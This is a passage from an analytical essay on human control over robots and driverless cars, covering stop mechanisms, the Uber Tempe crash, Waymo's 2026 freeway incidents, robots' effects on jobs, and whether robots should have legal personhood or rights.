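These robots need a minimum-risk state to move to when they cannot continue safely. The lifting robot should lower the resident onto the bed, the humanoid might crouch, and a robot carrying hot soup should put it down. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also suggests backing away under control, or continuing briefly with less force. Most of these responses need power, working sensors and a few seconds, so the lifting robot should check before each lift that its battery has enough charge to lower the resident from the highest point.

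A stop button can either let the robot's software choose how to reach a minimum-risk state or simply cut the power. The software may be faulty, but cutting the power may itself cause an accident. A robot could have both a button that sends it to its minimum-risk state and a separate power switch in case it keeps going. Staff would then have to know which one to use, perhaps with only a second to decide.

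A robot often cannot be safe the instant someone presses the button, so He and colleagues' demand is more realistic if "intervene" means that a person can at any point make the robot start moving towards safety.

### How much room a stop needs

Robots that work near people usually stop without anyone pressing a button. Sensors track the worker, and the robot stops if the worker comes closer than the protective separation distance. The method for calculating this distance appeared in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 in 2016, and the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated it. In slightly simplified notation, the distance is

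S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C + Z.

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot, v_r is the robot's speed towards the person, T_r is the time the robot takes to react, and T_s is the time it then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. C allows for a hand that reaches past the point where the sensors detect the person, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

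Suppose a worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption when nothing measures the worker's speed. The robot moves towards the worker at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and stops in another 0.3.

- The worker covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 metres.
- The robot covers 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it starts to brake.
- The robot covers ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 metres while braking, if it slows at a constant rate.

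These add up to 0.89 metres. If a scanner near the floor detects the worker's legs, an outstretched arm may already be 0.85 metres ahead of them. With that allowance and another 0.10 metres for measurement errors, the robot has to start reacting when the worker is 1.84 metres away.

| Situation | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|
| The robot above | 0.89 m |
| The same robot at 2 metres per second, taking 0.6 seconds to stop | 1.92 m |
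| The robot above, but a supervisor takes 1 second to notice the danger and press a button | 3.23 m |

Doubling the robot's speed more than doubles the distance it must keep from a worker, because the braking distance quadruples and the worker has more time to get closer. Relying on a supervisor to stop the robot is worse still, even if the supervisor reacts within a second. At close range, people are too slow to prevent most collisions by intervening. They have more influence beforehand, when they set limits on the robot's speed and how close it may come to anyone.

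### Why people stop watching

A supervisor can react within a second only if they are already paying attention. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an article about industrial plants and aircraft, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that is unlikely. Designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch for rare events on a quiet display for more than about half an hour.

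Automation also erodes the skills that people need to take over. An operator who rarely controls a process by hand gets worse at it, but has to step in when something unusual has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge concluded that operators of automated systems may need more skill than before. Better automation can make the problem worse because operators go longer between failures.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues covered 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control of an automated car. The average was about 2.7 seconds, though the averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20. A car at a normal motorway speed of 30 metres per second travels about 80 metres in 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they had been holding a phone or looking at something other than the road.

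Drivers take longer to resume control when nothing forces them to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) tested 26 drivers in a simulator and let them take over in their own time. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 for those who had been reading, but one driver took almost 26 seconds. Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over.

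People who supervise an automated system do not always stop paying attention. A 2019 MIT study of Tesla owners, led by Lex Fridman, found that they used Autopilot for about a third of their miles and still seemed to respond well to difficult situations. They may have stayed alert because Autopilot needed help fairly often. If so, the danger may be greatest when a system is reliable enough that people relax but still sometimes needs their help.

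### The Uber crash in Arizona

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed, and she could have interrupted the car at any moment by braking.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.

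The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, then did nothing for a second. Uber had built in this delay to prevent false alarms from causing sudden braking. The warning to the operator sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, far less than any of the measured takeover times.

The car had been travelling at about 19 metres per second, so it was over 100 metres away when it first detected Herzberg. If it could brake at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 26 metres to stop, which left the software about four seconds to decide to brake and still avoid hitting her.

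The operator had been looking at her phone during the trip and looked back at the road only about a second before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about their predictable loss of attention. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off while Uber's software was driving.

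Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and its maker, because the blame for an accident falls on the nearest human, who may have had little control over it. Her examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

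The Uber case fits this argument only in part. The operator had control, and watching a phone while supervising a test car is hard to excuse. But people in her position predictably lose attention, and Uber had removed several protections that would have mattered when she did. A company that can meet a demand for human control just by putting a person in the seat can also shift the blame to that person. Laws that require human oversight carry the same risk if they do not specify what the overseer must be able to do. A useful test from *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* is whether the person has the information, time and authority to intervene effectively.

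### High automation with high control

One response to these failures is to treat automation and human control as a trade-off, so that people regain control only if the machine does less. This view goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale from 1978, which runs from level 1, where the person makes every decision, to level 10, where the computer ignores the person. At level 6, the person has a limited time to veto an action before the computer carries it out.

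Shneiderman argues that a single scale is misleading, and replaces it with a grid on which automation and human control vary separately.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Riding a bicycle, playing the piano | Using a modern camera, riding in a lift |
| Low human control | A clock, a mousetrap, a land mine | An airbag, anti-lock brakes, a pacemaker |

A camera automatically sets the focus and exposure, but the photographer chooses the picture and can change the settings. Shneiderman thinks most complex tasks should be in this top-right part of the grid. The bottom right is for actions that leave no time for a person to intervene, such as deploying an airbag. Designers of airbags therefore have to earn trust by testing them extensively and monitoring how they perform in use.

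Shneiderman also sees too much human control as a danger. He approves of devices that stop a drunk driver from starting a car or a train driver from taking a bend too fast. The demand by Shneiderman and colleagues that people can always intervene should therefore not mean that every intervention must succeed.

The grid is a helpful correction, but most robots do not fit into one part of it. When a driverless car brakes for a child in 0.1 seconds, it acts too fast for a person to intervene, as an airbag does, yet the passenger has full control over the destination. Decisions such as whether to pass a stopped vehicle fall in between, because they take a few seconds. To establish that a robot has high human control overall, a designer has to consider each kind of decision and how much time it allows.

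Fridman (2018), in *Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, tries to keep people involved in these decisions. His principle of shared autonomy makes the driver responsible throughout, while the car does much of the driving. Several of his other principles are meant to make this workable. The car uses cameras to estimate where the driver is looking and how busy they are. It also displays what it has detected and how uncertain those detections are, so that the driver can judge its weaknesses realistically. Fridman calls this open display of flaws "imperfect by design".

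Fridman's approach addresses much of what went wrong in Tempe. A car that monitored its operator's eyes could have sounded an alarm or slowed down long before it reached Herzberg. However, the cameras intrude on the driver's privacy, and people can come to ignore frequent alarms. Shared autonomy also cannot help driverless cars such as robotaxis.

### Control without a hand on the switch

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) that people can control a machine that nobody is watching, under two conditions. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, but they intend their account to cover other systems too, including driverless cars.

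Their tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. A car meets this condition if it slows down when there is good reason to, even without an order. Their tracing condition requires at least one person who helps design or operate the system to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

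Uber's car failed the tracking condition. Everyone involved presumably wanted it to avoid pedestrians, but its software could not respond properly to one crossing outside a crosswalk. It also did badly on tracing. The operator could brake but could not see how the software was classifying Herzberg, and the engineers who understood the software were relying on the operator.

The stop button matters less on this account than for He and colleagues. A lift can be under meaningful human control with nobody supervising it, and a car can lack such control even when its operator can brake. This seems right, but the conditions are hard to apply. People's reasons conflict, as when a passenger is in a hurry and a road worker wants every car to slow down, and the tracking condition does not specify whose reasons should count. Tracing is also a matter of degree, because no single engineer fully understands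 a large learned model.

### Should a robot be a tool or a teammate?

The dispute over whether to treat robots as tools or teammates is partly about interruption. A person can simply switch off a drill, but a colleague might reasonably object to being interrupted at a bad moment.

Shneiderman argues that robots should be treated as tools because designers who imitate human teammates neglect what computers do better than people, such as using advanced sensors and displaying large amounts of information. He also thinks that treating robots as tools clarifies human responsibility. If a robot "teammate" makes a mistake, its maker may find it easier to blame the machine or the person working with it.

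The argument for treating newer machines as teammates starts from abilities that conventional tools lack. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, points out that an AI system can initiate actions and monitor a person's state while the person monitors the system. If performance depends on how well each compensates for the other's weaknesses, designers should study the pair together. Xu accepts that current AI is not an effective collaborator and that talk of teams could lead to a loss of human control, and therefore wants people to keep the final authority.

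Whether a robot is called a tool or a teammate probably matters less than who can overrule whom. Ordinary tools can block an instruction, as when a microwave will not start with its door open, and human teams can have a leader whose orders are final. It makes sense to treat orders to stop a robot differently from orders to start it. Anyone in danger should be able to order the robot to stop, and the robot should choose only how to stop safely. But if someone orders it to go ahead and its sensors detect a person in the way, it should refuse.

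A prankster could use this rule to keep stopping a delivery robot, and a thief could use it to stop a taxi and rob its passenger. The rule also works only if the robot detects the danger and recognises the order, which some of Waymo's cars failed to do in November 2026.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, a Waymo moved to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that workers could clear debris. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, several officers blocked its path with their vehicles, after which it stayed behind them. The highway patrol had not communicated with Waymo about the incident.

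California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company then paused its freeway rides in every market but continued testing with specialists behind the wheel. Waymo said its incidents in construction zones had caused no injuries or collisions.

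Waymo had already tried to fix the problem by recalling nearly 3,900 cars in June after similar incidents. According to a filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, cars had previously entered closed lanes because their software failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reported that 11 cars had entered closed freeway lanes since 1 October. Three of them did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo tightened its operating limits so that its cars would encounter fewer closures.

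Nobody at Waymo stopped the cars. The company's remote staff answer requests for advice and do not continuously monitor any car. *Advice, not control*, a February 2026 Waymo post, put the number of remote assistants on duty at about 70 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. When a car encounters something ambiguous, it sends a request, an assistant replies within seconds, and the car's software decides whether to use the advice.

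Waymo described the limits of its remote staff's role in a letter to Senator Edward Markey (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). They cannot steer or drive the cars, and the company does not rely on them to prevent collisions. A specially trained team in the US can prompt a car that has stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, but as of February nobody had used this tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

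Remote staff are often most useful after an incident. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the car braked and stopped by itself, and a remote assistant then called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

The weakness of this arrangement is that the car has to detect its own uncertainty. If its software classifies a closed lane as open, the car will not send a request, and no assistant will be watching. This resembles the weakness in Tempe, where the operator's warning depended on software that had misinterpreted the scene.

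More staff would not necessarily solve this. To watch every car, Waymo would need thousands of people on duty, each looking at a screen on which almost nothing happens, and Bainbridge's half-hour limit would apply to all of them. They would also work with a delay, for which Waymo gives a one-way median of 150 milliseconds for its US staff and 250 for those abroad. At 65 miles per hour, a car travels about 4 metres in 150 milliseconds and 7 in 250. The seconds a person needs to understand an unfamiliar scene matter much more, because the car covers almost 150 metres in five seconds.

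A person who has enough time to intervene can still make the wrong decision. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo with no passengers stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Waymo's software is supposed to reject unsafe advice but did not do so here, so the human intervention made the car less safe.

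We can't tell how typical this was. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* reports that all seven companies the senator asked, including Waymo and Tesla, refused to disclose how often remote staff help their cars. Waymo told him that the raw number would not be very informative, because the cars resolve most requests themselves before anyone answers. Even if that is true, Waymo could publish how many answers changed what a car did, and how many of those answers were mistakes.

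People on the road have fewer ways to intervene. New California rules, described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, require companies to respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds and let officials direct a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. Such an order could keep cars away from a planned closure, but it is much less useful for a moving traffic break, because a car at freeway speed travels nearly 900 metres in 30 seconds. The officers on Interstate 280 needed the car to respond to them directly, as human drivers do.

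Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns officers directing traffic at junctions. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (The Straits Times) reports that Waymo had finished the update for officers' signals by 6 November but was still developing the one for closed lanes.

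California's ban on Waymo robotaxis using freeways is a form of human control that avoids most of the problems with the others. It does not depend on a car requesting help or on anyone reacting within seconds, and the cars can safely use city streets instead. But it came only after repeated incidents, so it could not protect the workers in the construction zones at the time. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department will consider lifting the ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

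## What happens to human work and to the legal status of robots?

Even a robot that is safe, easy to stop and popular with its users can put people out of work. This concern belongs to the near- and medium-term phase, which He and colleagues reduce to two questions, what roles will remain for people and whether robots should have rights. They answer the first by saying that AI should complement people instead of replacing them, which would free people to take on more advanced roles. They hardly answer the second, writing that a machine cannot yet have the moral standing and dignity of a human and that no law clearly sets out what rights robots have.

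### Three levels of machine intelligence

He and colleagues borrow three levels of robotic intelligence from the consultancy PwC.

| Level | What the machine does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted | Takes over repetitive, standardised tasks | Manufacturing machines |
| Augmented | Works jointly with people, so that each learns from the other and the job changes | Surgical robots |
| Autonomous | Perceives, decides and acts without human intervention | Fully autonomous vehicles |

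The aim of adding to human abilities fits the middle level best. But the levels rank machines by their independence, which doesn't reliably predict what happens to workers. Machines at the "assisted" level by definition do tasks that people used to do, and welding robots have replaced many welders. A fully autonomous submarine that inspects pipelines too deep for divers may not replace anyone.

He and his colleagues also mention bank clerks, whose jobs changed when cash machines arrived. The economist James Bessen has shown that US banks kept hiring tellers as the machines spread, because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them. Teller numbers have since fallen as customers moved online, so the example is less reassuring now.

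### Why robot design cannot settle the matter

Suppose a warehouse employs 100 people to pick orders and buys robots that bring the shelves to them. The robots have all five properties of a trustworthy robot, and each picker can now handle 50% more orders. This is clearly augmentation, but the warehouse now needs only 67 people for the same number of orders. If lower prices bring in 20% more orders, it needs 80, and it needs all 100 only if orders rise by 50%. Some of the new orders probably come from a rival warehouse, whose staff may then lose their jobs even if it has no robots.

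The same robots can affect employment differently depending on demand, competition and what the employer does with the savings. An engineer can make a robot that helps the person using it, but cannot promise that the person will keep their job.

*The Impact of Robots* (2026), a position paper from the robot industry's international federation (IFR), also describes robots displacing some work, raising productivity, and leading to new tasks for people. The federation argues that robots can support employment and wages given the right skills and policies. That may be true, but robot designers do not control those skills or policies.

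Firms also have a reason to replace people with robots, whatever the designers intended. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026) used US Census data on manufacturers from 1992 to 2021 to compare similar firms on either side of state borders. A 10% rise in the minimum wage increased robot adoption by about 8% of the average rate, so if 50 firms in 1,000 would otherwise have adopted robots, about 54 would after the rise. The effect is modest, but it suggests that some firms buy robots to save on wages.

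### What industrial robots have done to jobs and pay

Graetz and Michaels, in *Robots at Work* (2018), compared industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, or about 5% to productivity over the period. They found no significant fall in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of employment shrank.

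Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2020 study, *Robots and Jobs*, compared local labour markets in the US and found larger losses. It estimated each area's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and how fast each industry was adopting them. According to the summary in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%.

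If 60% of adults have jobs, there are about 1,667 adults for every 1,000 workers, and 0.2% of 1,667 is about 3.3 jobs per robot. This matches Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, which reports that each new US robot replaced 3.3 jobs.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes evidence from Germany that each robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but that local growth in services offset the loss. Total employment can therefore hold steady while young people lose access to a type of job their parents had. In China, by contrast, economists quoted by Fortune (2022) found that exposure to robots reduced employment by 7.5% and hourly wages by 9%.

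At the other extreme, Chung and Lee estimated that each robot added between 13 and 16 US jobs, according to ITIF's *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16* (2023). They studied 2005 to 2016 and found early losses that later reversed. ITIF, a technology think tank, takes this as a sign that robots do not reduce employment overall. I am more cautious, because estimates ranging from 3.3 jobs lost to 16 gained per robot suggest that the effect depends heavily on the period and the method.

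There is more agreement on who gains and who loses. According to the World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020), hours worked at French firms that adopted robots rose by 10.9%. But a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use reduced employment across the industry by 3.2%. Adopters grew at their competitors' expense, so data from adopters alone would have suggested that robots create jobs.

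In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) used Dutch records from 2009 to 2020 to follow 333,000 individual industrial workers. They distinguished workers whose tasks a robot could do, such as routine blue-collar work, from other workers.

| Worker's tasks | Wage change after the firm adopts robots | The same, comparing each worker with their own earlier pay |
|---|---|---|
| A robot could do them | −5.4% | −1% |
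| A robot could not do them | +3.4% | +1.5% |

The effects in the last column are smaller because firms that buy robots already employ people with higher earning potential in the jobs robots can't do. Workers whose tasks a robot could do were also less likely to stay in work. Firms whose competitors adopted robots employed fewer people. The study counts a firm as an adopter once it has imported robots worth about €2,500. This threshold is low, but the results were similar with other thresholds.

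Robots can also harm the prospects of people who keep their jobs. In *Robotization and occupational mobility*, Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) used more than 18 million American CVs to trace which jobs lead to which others. They combined this with local wages to estimate the lifetime earnings a worker could expect in each occupation. To isolate the effect of robots, they used data on robot adoption in Europe, which reflects advances in the technology but not conditions in American towns.

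One more robot per 1,000 workers reduced expected lifetime earnings by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Lower wages accounted for two-thirds of the loss. The rest came from fewer moves into better-paid occupations, such as from the production line into management. People with 6 to 20 years' experience lost the most, and a college degree gave little protection. The estimate uses local industry mix as a stand-in for actual robot numbers, and it covers years only up to 2016.

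### The 47% forecast

In the best-known forecast of automation, *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers judged whether machines could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements and applied it to 702 occupations, using data on how much dexterity, creativity and social skill each requires.

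More Americans have jobs in 2026 than in 2013. This is consistent with Frey and Osborne's estimate, because they asked what machines could technically do and did not predict how many jobs would disappear. But they treated each occupation as a single unit. When Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) looked at the tasks individual workers reported, they put only 9% of US jobs at high risk, since most jobs include something that is hard to automate. Neither estimate accounts for whether a robot would be cheaper than a person.

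Frey and Osborne also combined software and robots, which affect different people. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026) finds that exposure to robots is highest in low-paid jobs that need little education or creativity. Exposure means that robots could do some of the work, not that they are doing it. Fortune (2026) reports that the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his team found that office AI disproportionately affected workers aged 22 to 25 in fields such as software engineering and customer service. A rise or fall in office jobs is therefore poor evidence about the effects of robots, as is a change in jobs exposed to robots about the effects of office AI.

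### Humanoids in factories and warehouses

Nearly all the research on employment concerns robot arms that repeat a fixed task. Humanoids might compete for a much wider range of work, because they can in principle use spaces and tools made for people. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites an estimate by the market research firm IDC that makers shipped close to 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

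How these robots are used is less clear. IDC estimates that about 70% went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres, and 30% to real-world work. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives a lower total of 19,100 but puts more than 70% of them in industrial and commercial use. The two counts presumably define "commercial" differently. A humanoid rented to dance in a shopping centre is in commercial use, but that is little evidence of how warehouse work will change.

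The best-documented warehouse deployment is small. Agility Robotics' two-legged robot Digit has moved more than 100,000 totes (plastic storage boxes) since 2024 for the logistics company GXO in Georgia. A person moving one tote a minute would do that in about 1,670 hours, less than a working year. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026), Agility lists three robots at GXO, and GXO's chief executive says the company has not yet made a return on its humanoids. Nobody has published how often a person has to help, so we can't tell how much work Digit saves.

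Humanoids are also slow, but they could make up for it by working longer hours. At a Chinese car-parts factory described in City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*, a humanoid takes 35 to 40 seconds to load a part and a skilled worker takes about 15. In an eight-hour shift, the worker could load 1,920 parts and the robot about 770. Running all day and night, the robot could load about 2,300, slightly more than the worker could in one shift, if we ignore charging and repairs. With a success rate of 98%, it would also fail about 15 times every eight hours, and someone would have to sort out each failure.

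Figure's humanoid robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts for BMW in South Carolina over 11 months. BMW describes such robots as a supplement to its existing automation. Sellers points out that deployments like these cover one task in one controlled area.

Companies plan to deploy many more humanoids. GXO may deploy up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). Tesla now expects to deliver its Optimus robots to customers in late 2027, and Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, lists hands, durability and AI as the remaining obstacles. Humanoids have had little effect on employment so far, but that is weak evidence of what will happen if these plans succeed.

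### A stranger in the robot

With home robots, it can be hard to tell replacement from augmentation. 1X sells a humanoid robot called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month. According to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, the first owners get a robot that does only basic chores by itself. For anything else, they can book a 1X employee in the US who puts on a virtual-reality headset, sees through NEO's cameras and moves its arms. In an early press test, a person controlled NEO's every movement, and it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing.

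1X is open about this arrangement. The owner has to approve each session, and lights on the robot's head change colour while an operator is connected. The company promises to blur people in the video. Owners can also mark rooms as off limits, though NEO then can't clean them.

A household that replaces its cleaner with such sessions moves the cleaning job to an operator who may be thousands of miles away. The sessions also train NEO's software, so the operators are helping to automate their own work. But owners can also control NEO themselves through a headset. Someone who can no longer bend down could use the robot to tidy their own home, which would be a clear case of augmentation.

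### Designing work around people

If robot design is not enough, designing the work around the robot might achieve more. The European Commission set out this approach in the policy brief *Industry 5.0* (Breque, De Nul and Petridis, 2021), where it asks industry to be human-centric, sustainable and resilient as well as efficient. Its main demand is that companies adapt technology to workers rather than the reverse. The brief has no legal force, so its effect depends on decisions in each workplace.

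The first of these is when to involve the staff. A 2002 EU directive requires employers above a certain size to inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to change substantially how work is organised, though it does not give them a veto. Consultation is most useful before the company chooses a robot, because more can be changed then than after installation, and staff may know, for example, that half the boxes arrive damaged or that the night shift works alone.

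Employers also have to decide which tasks go to robots and which to people. The easy option is to automate whatever the robot can do and leave people the rest, which in the Chinese factory might mean waiting for the next of 15 failures. Bainbridge found that people do this kind of work badly. A better job might combine setting up the line, checking quality and handling problems for several robots, with enough variety to keep the person alert and skilled.

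A robot's speed can set the pace of the person working next to it. Nexithon Technologies reports that a Chinese robot cut the time for a seat-belt part from 18 seconds to 12.9. If a person does the next step by hand, parts would arrive at 279 an hour instead of 200, and the person would have to work about 40% faster. A store of parts between the two stations would let the worker vary their pace and take breaks, but it would not help for long if the employer raised the hourly target to match the robot.

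Some evidence suggests that pace affects injuries. *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (2025), by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots. Severe injuries were about 40% lower in the robotic warehouses, but less severe injuries were about 77% higher, an increase that an employer would miss by counting only severe injuries. The robots seem to have removed some dangerous work while making the rest faster and more repetitive.

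Training, the usual answer to lost jobs, helps only if it leads to a better job. Petrova and colleagues recommend apprenticeships with qualifications that other employers recognise, because robots seem to block the routes into better jobs. They are sceptical of rules that would keep a human attendant in every driverless taxi, since passively watching a car is unlikely to become a career. Passive watching is also a poor way to keep the car safe, as the Uber crash in Arizona showed.

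Good work design can therefore improve the jobs that remain. It does little for workers who suffer when their employer's competitor buys robots, because nobody consults them, or for school leavers the factory never hires. These people need help from outside the firm, such as income support, retraining or new employers in the area, and governments have to decide whether to pay for it out of the productivity gains.

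### Sophia and the electronic person

In October 2017, Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a humanoid made by Hanson Robotics. According to He and colleagues, Sophia was the first humanoid AI robot to become a citizen of any country. It was unclear what rights or duties came with the title, so the episode is better evidence about publicity than about the legal status of robots. Critics also pointed out that Sophia appeared without a headscarf or a male guardian, unlike Saudi women at the time.

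The European Parliament had made a more serious suggestion that February in a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. It asked the Commission to consider ways of compensating people harmed by robots, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The resolution did not create such a status, and the Commission never proposed one.

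More than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics objected to legal personhood for robots in an open letter in 2018. They argued that the idea was based on an overestimate of what robots could do and that no existing type of legal person was a suitable model. If robots had the status of natural persons, they could claim human rights such as dignity or pay. The company and trust models both assume that people direct the legal person. By October 2020, the European Parliament had come to agree, stating in another resolution that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

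The US states of Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. Utah's law also denies it to animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from marrying or owning property.

### Who would pay?

The practical argument for electronic personhood is that a robot may cause harm when nobody is clearly at fault. The maker may have followed good practice and the owner may have used the robot properly, but the robot learned behavior that neither could have foreseen. If the robot were a legal person with its own money, the victim would at least know whom to sue. Legal personhood does not require feelings. Companies are legal persons, and admiralty law has long allowed claims against a ship itself.

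A robot has only the money someone gives it. Suppose a delivery robot holds a fund of €50,000 and causes an injury worth €400,000. If the robot alone is liable, the victim gets an eighth of what they are owed, and the company that profited from the robot pays nothing more. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant (2017) warned that people could use robots as liability shields in this way. Punishing the robot would not help either, because it has nothing it cares about losing.

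A fund large enough to cover any likely claim, which supporters of robot personhood could propose, is in effect insurance. The law can require a robot's owner to buy insurance without making the robot a person, so personhood adds nothing for the victim. The case for personhood would be stronger for a robot that had no owner and earned its own income, but the robots now in factories and homes all belong to someone.

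California has blocked a similar way of avoiding liability. Since January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This rule fits human-centric AI because it gives the people who control a robot a reason to keep controlling it.

### Could a robot deserve rights?

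Lawmakers can assign liability in whatever way is most practical, but they cannot settle by a vote whether a machine has moral status. A being has moral status if its interests matter for its own sake.

Schwitzgebel and Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015) that if an AI had the same psychological and social characteristics as a person, it would deserve the same moral consideration. Being made of silicon or designed by someone would not justify treating it worse. This seems right, but it concerns a possible machine. The dispute over actual robots is about whether they feel anything, and there is no agreed test for that.

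A robot's behaviour is weak evidence of feeling, since its maker can easily program it to cry out when someone kicks it. The makers of companion robots also have a commercial reason to program such reactions. Sophia's facial expressions and a robotic cat's purr were designed to produce sympathy, so our sympathy for these machines is weak evidence that they feel anything.

Kate Darling, a researcher on human-robot interaction, has suggested protecting lifelike robots because cruelty to them might make people crueller to animals or to one another. A law based on this reasoning could restrict how people treat such robots without giving the robots any rights, much as a law can protect a historic building. Justifying it would also require evidence that cruelty to robots has this effect.

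If robots can suffer and we ignore it, the harm could be very large, because manufacturers can make so many of them. But if they can't suffer and we give them rights, we may sacrifice people's interests for nothing. A right not to be switched off would be especially harmful, since it would conflict with He and colleagues' demand that people can interrupt a robot at any point.

Animal welfare law suggests that robots could have some legal protection without full personhood. A farmer may not torture a cow but still decides where it goes. If good evidence emerged that some robots could suffer, the law could similarly forbid cruelty to them while leaving people in control and liable for what the robots do.

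## Does the principle hold if machines come to exceed human abilities?

The safeguards described so far depend on people being able to judge what a robot is doing. A worker can see that an arm is about to hit someone, and an investigator can find the frozen sensor in a log. People may no longer be able to make such judgements in the longer-term phase, which concerns machines that match or exceed human abilities. He and colleagues want developers to avoid superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities across most domains, but they also present human-level machine intelligence as a goal for human-centric AI.

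### A goal that borders on a danger

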